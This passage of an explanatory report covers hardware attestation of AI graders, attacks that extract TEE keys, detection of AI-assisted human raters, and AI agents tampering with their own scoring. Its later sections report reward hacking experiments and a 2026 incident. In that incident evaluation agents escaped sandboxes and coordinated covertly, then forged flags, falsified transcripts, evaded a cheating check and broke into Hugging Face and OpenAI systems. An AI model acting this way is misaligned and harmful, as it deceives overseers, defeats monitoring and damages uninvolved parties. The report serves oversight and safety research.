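Jin and colleagues simulated cheating by changing a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100. The check caught every change, as it should if the cryptography works. Running in the TEE made the system 34 per cent slower on average, and producing a report took another tenth of a second. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, compared with about 1 cent for a minimal server for the agent, because the TEE needed much more memory.

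They stress that proving a guardrail ran does not prove that the agent is safe. In their tests, one guardrail caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content. The developer can also study the guardrail, which has to be public, and design an agent that gets around it. Similarly, a system that can read a published grader's tests can write a program tailored to them.

The agent might also exploit a flaw in the public program and bypass the guardrail from inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers supply only text instructions, not executable code. A unit-test service can't do this because it has to run the code that the AI system submits. It could run that code in a separate TEE or on another machine and send only the outputs to the grader. The code could then influence the grader only through those outputs, which are much easier to check than a running program.

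In the experiments, the guardrail called language models on outside servers. The attestation report covered the code that made the calls, but not the weights of the models it called. If a reward service called an outside reward model in this way, the attestation would show which address the service contacted, but not what was running there.

### From a score to a training run

A training program may read more examples than fit in a TEE's memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the host can alter them. Hashing the whole file beforehand doesn't help if the host changes an example after the hashing but before the program reads it.

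*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) hashes each example as the program reads it. Training programs usually read examples in random order, so the measured-boot rule would give a different result each time. *PAL*M* instead turns each example into a large number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime, so the order of reading doesn't affect the result. It attaches each example's position in the file before hashing it, so the host can't supply example 7 when the program requests example 12.

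Chantasantitam and colleagues' system runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100. For each operation, the signed report covers the operation's name, the random challenge and hashes of its inputs and outputs. One report can confirm that a particular model came from fine-tuning another model on a particular dataset, and a second can confirm that the resulting model gave a particular answer. The two are linked because the output hash in the first report matches the input hash in the second. The researchers also used an automated prover to check that an attacker within their assumptions could not forge or replay a report.

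The table gives their running times with the data on disk where the operation used a dataset.

| Operation | Without these measurements | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Testing Llama 3.1 on general knowledge | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| A session of 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
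| A single prompt to Llama 3.1 | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Calculating statistics about a large dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes |

The measurements added little to the running time of long calculations but a lot to that of short ones. Hashing an example took about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the program did with it. Most of the delay for a single prompt came from hashing the model, which a session has to do only once. If a submission's unit tests took two seconds, hashing it would add roughly a tenth of a per cent. Producing a signed report took around a second, so a reward service would do better to attest its signing key once than to request a new report for every reward. Both columns come from a machine already running TDX, so the figures exclude the overhead of TDX itself.

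Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that a model fits on one graphics chip, in compressed form if necessary, and leave training across many machines to future work, but leading developers' models need many machines. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider it impractical to fine-tune large models entirely inside TEEs. In their system, AFTUNE, the provider trains at full speed on ordinary hardware and commits to hashes of intermediate results. The customer later picks small blocks at random, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps, and a TEE recalculates them. As with random inspections of chip enclosures, this is likely to expose widespread cheating, but a provider that needed to falsify only one block would probably escape detection.

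A monitor could check rewards in the same way by rerunning a random sample of submissions. This would expose changes to the stored rewards but not a submission that exploits the grader, because that submission would earn the same false reward again.

None of these four systems attests a full reward pipeline. Schnabl and colleagues attest how a program arrived at a score, while Chantasantitam and colleagues attest training on a fixed dataset. Attesting a full pipeline would require linking each submission to the model that wrote it, the reward to the grader and its tests, and the next version of the model to the rewards that shaped it. The model changes throughout training, so every update would need new links. The existing parts suggest that someone could build this for a small model, but the cost for a large one is unknown.

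### Attacks on the hardware

All these systems rely on the processor to keep its attestation key secret. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker with physical access to a server and control of its operating system could extract the key. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and exploited a weakness in how the processor encrypts memory. Their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

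Researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. An attacker with such a key can sign a report that describes the approved grader while running any program outside a TEE. The researchers also made software running outside a TEE pass Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer. Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on the same combination of Intel and Nvidia hardware, and they exclude physical attacks from their security claims. A related attack recovered secret keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors.

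Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same view and says AMD plans no fix. Schneier replies that TEEs are supposed to guard against exactly this threat of physical access. The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company's guards and mainly fears its other customers, but it doesn't help a monitor who suspects the company itself. A server processor has no membrane that erases its keys when someone tampers with the machine, and Intel told the researchers that a software update can't repair the memory encryption.

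Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in one. These measures make the attack harder, but they bring back the need to trust whoever guards the building.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a flaw in how AMD's processors set up their internal connections. The flaw let software read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine and forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack worked every time and needed no code inside the victim's virtual machine. The attacker must control the host computer, as a dishonest cloud company would.

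### When the suspect is the software in training

How much these attacks matter depends on whom the monitor suspects. *TEE.fail* is a serious problem for an outside auditor checking which grader a company used, because the possible attacker is the company itself, which owns the servers and may have months to work on them. Governments are even harder to guard against. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI models in use and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

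A developer worried about its own AI system is in a better position because it owns the servers and wants the rewards to be right. The system in training would have to get a person to attach a device to a memory chip, so the cheapest physical attack is largely irrelevant. A software attack like Schlüter and colleagues' is more relevant, but a submission would first have to escape its sandbox and take control of the host computer.

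An agent with permission to edit files could more easily change the tests or the grader before the service starts. Attestation is well suited to catching this, because the hashes will no longer match. It also catches honest mistakes, such as a colleague loading last month's tests. But if the agent can also edit the source code from which the monitor calculates the expected hashes, its change will become part of the approved version. The list of expected hashes and the program that checks against it therefore need to be somewhere the agent can't reach, and a person or an independent program has to review changes before their hashes go on the list.

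The agent could also leave every file alone and exploit the running grader. In a few of the illegitimate research-agent runs described at the start, the agent tampered with the scorer, and attestation might have exposed this where the agent changed the scorer's files. Most of the runs relied on leaked test data, and attestation would usually have confirmed that the scorer in those runs was genuine. A TEE can help with leaks by keeping the test answers encrypted until the grader needs them, provided that the submission runs somewhere else.

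Restarting the grader from a clean copy for each submission would limit the damage from an exploit. Schnabl and colleagues do this for each user's session so that nothing remains in memory from the last one. A submission that took over the grader could then falsify only its own reward. In training, though, a false reward makes later submissions more likely to use the same exploit, which would still work because each fresh copy of the grader has the same bug.

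Signed records are most useful after someone has found such a bug. If the developer has kept the submissions, it can check them against the hashes in the log, run them through a corrected grader and see which rewards change. It can then restore a version of the model saved before the first false reward. This works only if the exploit couldn't also falsify the log, which is a good reason to keep the signing key on a machine that never runs the AI system's code.

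## Checking that feedback for AI training is human judgement

Attestation can show which reward model a server loaded, but not whether the ratings behind that model came from people. Developers often buy these ratings online from workers who use their own computers at home. A worker paid by the task can earn more per hour by letting an AI do the rating. The rater is therefore in much the same position as a host, because the developer relies on a judgement it did not see being made, from someone who may gain by faking it.

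In a typical task, the rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

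probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*_B − *r*_A))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 for A raises it to 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the AI system to write answers that score highly.

With enough ratings, random mistakes largely cancel out. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that this works only if each choice is a noisy sample of the same stable preference. If many raters copy the same AI, its mistakes skew their ratings in the same direction, and collecting more ratings won't correct this. A developer could pay thousands of people for their judgement and still train its system on the preferences of another developer's chatbot.

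A developer therefore needs to know whether a person is at the keyboard, whether the answer is that person's own, and whether it expresses a settled judgement. A check that settles one of these questions may give no information about the others.

### Is there a person?

Online surveys have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" on a particular line, to catch careless people and simple bots. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent to test whether such checks still work. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes his program, in which one layer reads and operates the survey page and the other, a language model, chooses the answers. The model gets a randomly drawn age, income, education and home state, and a record of its earlier answers so that it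 stays consistent. The program pauses for a realistic reading time, moves the mouse as a person would, and types letter by letter with occasional typos.

The program passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention-check trials. One question told people to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Its general knowledge was more likely to expose it, since it identified about 75 per cent of American state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistic for a typical person. But it scored 95.5 per cent when playing someone with a postgraduate degree and only 30 per cent when playing someone who had not finished high school.

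Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a managed panel. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch, which recruit people for paid online studies, verify their members' identities, track each account's behaviour across surveys and look for groups of accounts that act alike. Rothschild and colleagues also criticise Westwood for withholding the code, which prevents others from testing the result. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

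The distinction is sound, but an identity check at sign-up doesn't show who uses the account later. CloudResearch requires government identification and a matching selfie, but concedes that an AI agent could still get in through a stolen identity or a compromised account. People also sell accounts, and the buyer of a verified account doesn't have to pass the check. CloudResearch cofounder Leib Litman found Facebook posts offering worker identification numbers for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older platform with looser controls, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

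Litman's team also found that many suspected bots were people. In studies between 2018 and 2023, the team showed pictures of objects to MTurk respondents with a history of poor data. The objects have different names in American and Indian English, and 96 per cent of the respondents gave the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. They were not the Americans the researchers thought they had recruited. The team also later met suspected bots in video interviews.

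### How many AI agents are there?

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, an April 2026 study of 5,200 respondents, reported AI agents in 11 to 16 per cent of responses from MTurk and 1 per cent or less elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* gave the figures as under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16 per cent of 400 from a thirteenth, whereas the study's abstract refers to 13 samples from 10 platforms. The article also described the flagged responses as text probably not written by a human, but the study's detector looked for automated agents, so the low figure doesn't cover people who pasted in answers from a chatbot.

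Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, and one other author work for the company, and a third has advised it. Westwood declined an invitation to take part and says nobody can verify the claims, because Prolific has not given outside researchers access to the detector.

In a test before the study, the detector flagged all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and none of the 124 that people had completed. That is a good result, but a detector that misses 2 per cent of such agents would have about an 8 per cent chance of catching all 125. The test used popular chatbots and an agent made by Prolific, which may be easier to catch than an agent designed to evade this detector.

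The flagged responses showed poor comprehension and consistency, whereas AI agents that Gordon's team ran through the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that the detector had mostly found old-fashioned scripted bots. But the result would be the same if the detector had caught the crude bots and missed the capable ones, and only independent testing could distinguish the two explanations. Gordon expects the situation to change and told Retraction Watch that it was hard to predict even a couple of months ahead.

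*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another 2026 study, found more cause for concern. Between 6 and 41 per cent of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. The rates were 6 per cent on Prolific, 10 per cent on CloudResearch and about 40 per cent on MTurk. Because some people fail by mistake, the Prolific figure suggests that agents gave at most about 4 per cent of the responses there. The true share could be lower, because people at home may be more distracted than people in a laboratory and fail more often. Both studies found much worse results on MTurk than on Prolific, regardless of who funded the research.

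When AI agents are rare, even a good test can reject more people than agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a video check that 98 per cent of Prolific respondents passed, compared with only 17 per cent of AI agents. If agents gave 10 of every 1,000 responses, the check would reject about 8 agents and 20 people, and those people might lose their pay.

Researchers can also suspect bots where there may be none. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that bots had entered one of their Prolific datasets, based on patterns in response times. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that such patterns can't establish that bots were present.

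### Is the answer the person's own?

People whose identity a platform has verified also use AI. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3 per cent of respondents said they had used it to answer open-ended survey questions.

The best evidence on what reduces AI use by crowd workers comes from experiments in 2023 by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. They had already estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of MTurk workers used AI to summarise scientific abstracts. A few weeks later, they gave the same kind of task to 161 workers on Prolific. They trained a classifier on AI-written summaries and on human summaries written before such tools existed. It attributed about a third of the new summaries to AI. The classifier had no data on copying and pasting, but it flagged 55 per cent of the summaries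 from workers who had pasted text and only 9 per cent of the others. Gordon and Rothschild, who both consider the alarm about autonomous agents overstated, co-wrote the paper.

They then assigned 720 workers at random to nine combinations of requests and technical barriers. With neither, AI use was an estimated 27.6 per cent. It fell to 15.9 per cent when they asked workers directly not to use AI and displayed the abstract as an image, which prevented copying. A gentler request to summarise "in your own words" had no statistically significant effect. Asking workers afterwards was also unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 who left the clearest signs of AI use, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

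Barriers can also remove evidence. If a researcher disables pasting, a determined worker can still retype the AI's answer, and the researcher loses pasting as one of the best clues that the worker used AI. In the terms used for seals and enclosures, the barrier makes the task more tamper-resistant but less tamper-evident.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found an even larger gap between platforms. In mid-2025 they gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded their keystrokes, mouse movements and pasting. They suspected AI use in under 10 per cent of responses on Prolific and over 80 per cent on MTurk. They suspected none among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use AI, but so few would have used it anyway that this is weak evidence that the request worked. Disabling pasting on MTurk lowered the quality of the data. Xu and Malkin could not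 confirm which answers came from AI.

The Prolific figure is well below the one third that Veselovsky and colleagues reported, perhaps because giving opinions for five minutes is less tedious than summarising scientific papers. Raters may be more tempted to use AI when comparing two long chatbot answers than when answering an opinion survey. But none of these studies measured AI use among the people leading developers hire to rate answers.

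*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed workers using AI, most often from the style of the writing or a suspiciously fast finish. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in part of the survey. The paper concludes that reliable detection of AI use in written answers is not yet feasible.

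### Scoring raters against one another

Writing style and keystrokes are little help when a rater only clicks on answer A or B. Peer prediction uses only the choices, scoring raters by how well their answers predict other raters' answers, so nobody needs to know the correct ones. But two raters who copy the same chatbot will agree perfectly and score well. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving raters credit only for how much their answers help predict other raters' answers beyond what an AI's own answer already predicts.

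Suppose a developer asks an AI to judge many comparisons and picks ten where the AI prefers A. Two honest raters, Ben and Ana, each prefer A in six of the ten and B in the other four, and they agree with each other on eight. Carl copies the AI, so he answers A every time, and Dora tosses a coin for each answer.

The developer counts how often each rater matches Ben on the same comparison, then subtracts how often they would match if one of the rater's ten answers were paired with one of Ben's at random. For Ana, 6 × 6 pairs match on A and 4 × 4 match on B, so 52 of the 100 possible pairs match.

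| Rater, compared with Ben | Matches on the same comparison | Matches between random comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who judges for herself | 80% | 52% | 0.28 |
| Carl, who copies the AI | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Dora, who tosses a coin | 50% on average | 50% | 0 |

Ana scores well because her answers help predict which comparisons Ben will decide differently from the AI. Carl's answers never help predict this. If the developer compared Carl with another copier, the two would match 100 per cent of the time on both counts and score zero, whereas a simple count of agreements would rank them above Ana. The developer repeats the calculation for the comparisons where its AI prefers B and takes a weighted average of the results.

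An honest rater who happened to agree with the AI on everything would score zero too, because the method measures whether people add information, not whether they cheated. It also works best when the developer and the cheats use the same AI. Zhang and colleagues found that, with the same model, people's answers predicted one another better than the AI's answers predicted theirs. With different models, the AI's answers often still had some predictive power, which could earn a copier credit. The method also offers no firm protection against someone who forms a real opinion and then blends it with the AI's.

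Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers by raters from Prolific, replacing some of the raters with simulated cheats. The chance that a genuine rater scored higher than a cheat averaged 85 per cent, against 65 to 70 per cent for four other methods. That is accurate enough to help decide whose work to examine, but not to dismiss people automatically. The simulated cheats who used AI copied every answer from it, so a real rater who copied only the tedious ones would be harder to spot. The developer also needs at least two people to rate the same comparison, which doubles the cost if it would otherwise have paid for one rating.

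### Is it a settled judgement?

People answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on some issues, people asked the same question months apart gave almost random answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same thing happens when people rate AI systems. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described above.) One rater in their data saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with an offer of help, and scored that same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two differently worded versions of the same request, for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0.

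The paper's appendix indicates that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 11.3 per cent of prompts, rather than the 18.6 per cent in its headline claim. Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset of 150 prompts, each rated for harm by the same 100 people. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and recorded whether most of the panel scored a prompt above 50. When they drew panels only from the more consistent half of the raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. It changed for 11 prompts when they instead removed the more consistent half and used only the less consistent raters. The headline figure probably adds the two results, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent.

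Even 11.3 per cent is probably high for ordinary data. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the *PluriHarms* dataset to study disagreement and deliberately took 64 per cent of its prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Raters are often almost evenly split on such prompts, so using any random half of them might change some verdicts.

The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. But prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who carefully distinguished between them could look inconsistent, while one who gave them all high harm scores would look consistent. That might help explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

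The reversed verdicts are therefore weak evidence that raters lack settled views. The repeated ratings of identical exchanges are better evidence, though Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly good and the other clearly bad.

To test how firmly raters hold on to a choice, Wu asked fifty people on Prolific to compare pairs of AI answers and explain their decisions. On 200 occasions, the page asking for the explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to report the swap 91 per cent of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Asking raters to confirm their earlier choices is therefore a poor way to find out whether someone has altered the records. The result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, since people may trust the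 page or forget an unfamiliar text.

Unreliable ratings can also escape the usual quality checks. Wu trained reward models after reversing some of the raters' choices. Reversing 10 per cent of them lowered one model's accuracy at predicting preferences by less than a percentage point. Halving the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers required reversing about 16 per cent of choices for a small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. Reversing the 30 per cent of choices that were the closest calls did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30 per cent. Raters are least likely to have a firm view on close calls.

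Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters some items twice, far enough apart that they won't remember their first answer. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 job. The repeats can expose random answers, but someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will be consistent while judging something the developer didn't intend. A rater can also be consistently wrong, for instance if the model's output has misled them. A rater who copies a chatbot's answers may pass more easily than one who judges the items themselves, because the chatbot may give the same answer both times.

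### What each check costs in privacy

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to establish that someone is a real person without revealing who. An issuer checks that the applicant is a person who has not enrolled before, for example by examining a passport or scanning an iris, and then provides a cryptographic credential. The holder can use it to open one account on a rating platform without giving a name. This reveals less to the platform than an identity check does, but the issuer may have to handle sensitive biometric data. The privacy gain is smaller if the platform needs the rater's bank details to pay them. The holder can still sell the credential, or open the account honestly and then copy every answer from a chatbot.

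Finding out who produced an answer requires watching the work. CloudResearch records sessions, mouse movements, typing rhythms and device details. These recordings are good at catching pasted text, but they can't show that a rater read a chatbot's opinion on a phone just before choosing an answer. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* warns that even checks based on internet addresses need careful assessment under European data protection rules.

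A supervised workplace can close that gap if it bans phones and limits the computers to the rating program. The supervisor sees who is working, but raters give up the privacy of working at home. The developer also loses anyone who can't travel to the site. Gordon says in-person samples are typically less diverse than online ones, a serious drawback when the ratings are supposed to represent many people's values.

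| Check | Is there a person? | Is the answer their own? | Is it a settled judgement? | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document and selfie | Yes, at sign-up | No | No | High: name, document and face |
| Proof of personhood | Yes, at enrolment | No | No | Low for the platform, possibly high for the issuer |
| Recording the session | Often | Sometimes, mainly for written answers | No | High: continuous record of behaviour |
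| Supervised workplace | Yes | Usually | No | High: direct observation |
| Peer prediction | Not directly | Not proved, but a low score is a reason to look closer | Partly, because random answers score near zero | Low: compares ratings only |
| Repeated questions | No | No | Partly | Low: links one rater's answers |

The two cheapest checks in the table require the developer to know which ratings came from the same rater. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that the datasets available for analysis don't reliably include this information. A developer could supply it without revealing names by giving each rater a permanent random number. But a long enough record of someone's opinions on politics, religion and health might identify them, so the numbered ratings would still need protection.

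## AI agents that interfered with their own scoring

Human raters can corrupt an AI system's training, and so can the system itself, by interfering with its own score. Researchers first showed this in experiments that made cheating easy, and developers have since found it in ordinary training and testing.

### Experiments with easy exploits

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained language models on a series of tasks with easy exploits. In the early tasks, a model could earn reward by flattering the user, and in a later one by marking unfinished items on a checklist as done. The models then got a task in which they could reach the code that calculated their reward, and they rewrote it in under 1 per cent of trials. Nobody had rewarded them for tampering with this code, so they had carried the behaviour over from simpler kinds of cheating.

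Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested newer models on small grid games. The researchers recorded both the observed reward and a hidden reward that measures how well the model does the intended task. In one game, the task is to water tomatoes, but the observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, and the model can change its own view so that they all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of observed reward but only 3.4 of hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both, so it gained nothing from the false view.

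The models may not have known that they were cheating, because the instructions did not explain the games' goals. When Çağatan and Zhao explained the goal of a different game to the Qwen model, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well short of the maximum of about 45. They also trained smaller models to increase the observed reward, and the gap between the observed reward and the hidden score widened.

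### Cheating in ordinary training and testing

Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score in a way that its designers did not intend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes reward hacking in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), in tests that were not set up to encourage it. METR found it by monitoring the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It concluded that the models were aware that cheating went against the user's intentions and cheated anyway.

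In 2026, OpenAI searched its past training runs and found similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the environment that held the original and copied it. The copy matched the original, so the agent received its reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. The comparison was accurate, but it no longer measured whether the agent could write the library.

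Most of the cheating was milder, such as finding answers on public websites. OpenAI notes that users sometimes want a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide in training which shortcuts count as cheating. But cheating and attempts to get around the limits of the test environment became more common during training runs that contributed to a model central to a much more serious incident.

### The Hugging Face break-in

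In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally limit hacking to measure the models' full ability.

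As a safeguard, each agent worked in an isolated sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. Agents used this service to post messages to one another, and later exploited weaknesses in it to reach the internet.

The agents had a strong incentive to look for another way to pass, because some of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board.

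Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent coordinated much of the wider effort to cheat and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

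Within about four hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce a correct flag without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they spent days trying to defeat that check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not implemented the check, and a flag produced without an attack would have passed.

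Their efforts reached several parts of the measuring channel.

| Part of the channel | What agents tried to do | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| The flag | Produce it without completing the task | Succeeded within about four hours |
| The program under attack | Replace it with one that was easier to attack | Put a substitute where a test could have loaded it, but OpenAI found no sign that any test did |
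| The transcript | Hide the cheating | Falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated |
| The scorer | Learn how it worked and trick it | Broke into Hugging Face in search of information |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says the agents also obtained private files from other cybersecurity tests.

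The two reports differ on the transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' 7 per cent unless OpenAI means that nobody altered the logs after they were written. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could disguise one command as another while it ran, so the transcript was false from the start, like the signed record of a seismometer that someone has shaken. The falsified entries the investigators saw were all small and looked like tests of the technique.

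### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked. In a shorter account of the investigation under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that this was the reason agents most often gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. Some agents looked for solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted passwords or shared computing resources.

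The investigators' explanation fits the sequence of events better. The agents could already generate correct flags but lacked a way to make them look legitimately obtained. Still, a model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acts. The investigators also had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

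Both reports found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people; their main target was the automated scorer. One of the worst exceptions was an agent that proposed a malicious code change and described it misleadingly. An agent trying only to fool a grader can still do serious damage to others, such as Hugging Face, which had no part in the scoring.

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. It could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to improve them, and did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

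### How the break-in came to light

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found the agents communicating through the package service, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

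On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it failed. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control. Staff then rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, a week after the main attack, while investigating an alert about activity inside its own network.

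That alert concerned another set of intrusions. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. The agents had therefore reached part of the equipment meant to detect them.

On 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, according to the company's account, quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An attestation report could reveal the changed settings if it covered them, but it would not reveal that the agents had copied the code. Having the code would help an agent tailor its answers to the grader.

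### How strong is the evidence?

The July incident is much better evidence of capability than the earlier experiments because nobody had designed the tasks to teach cheating, and the agents broke into real systems whose owners were trying to keep intruders out. It also shows that agents can combine what they learn. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

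It is much less clear how often agents would do this in ordinary use. The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched in these tests, but that proportion doesn't show how often an agent would cheat on its own, because the first agents to use the board helped and recruited others. The setting was also unusual, with models told to hack, safeguards turned off and many tasks that no model could solve. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more time to reason.

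After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents attacked systems outside their task. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the same instructions and software as its customers' models, which suggests that the test conditions strongly affected the behaviour. But the result is preliminary, OpenAI was testing its own products, and one can't tell from a ratio how often the behaviour occurs among customers.

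Developers other than OpenAI have had similar incidents. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during tests before release. METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Estimating how often such incidents happen would also require the number of runs without one. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

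In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 published studies of behaviours that might prevent developers from reliably predicting or steering an AI system. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole behaviour and applied to real use, and they reached a cautious verdict.

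The evidence on reward hacking was rated "weakly plausible". Two independent studies provided support, including cases in which models progressed from simple gaming to tampering with their reward despite standard countermeasures. But the behaviour occurred at low rates, and the studies had not confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. The rating describes the strength of the evidence and is not a probability estimate.

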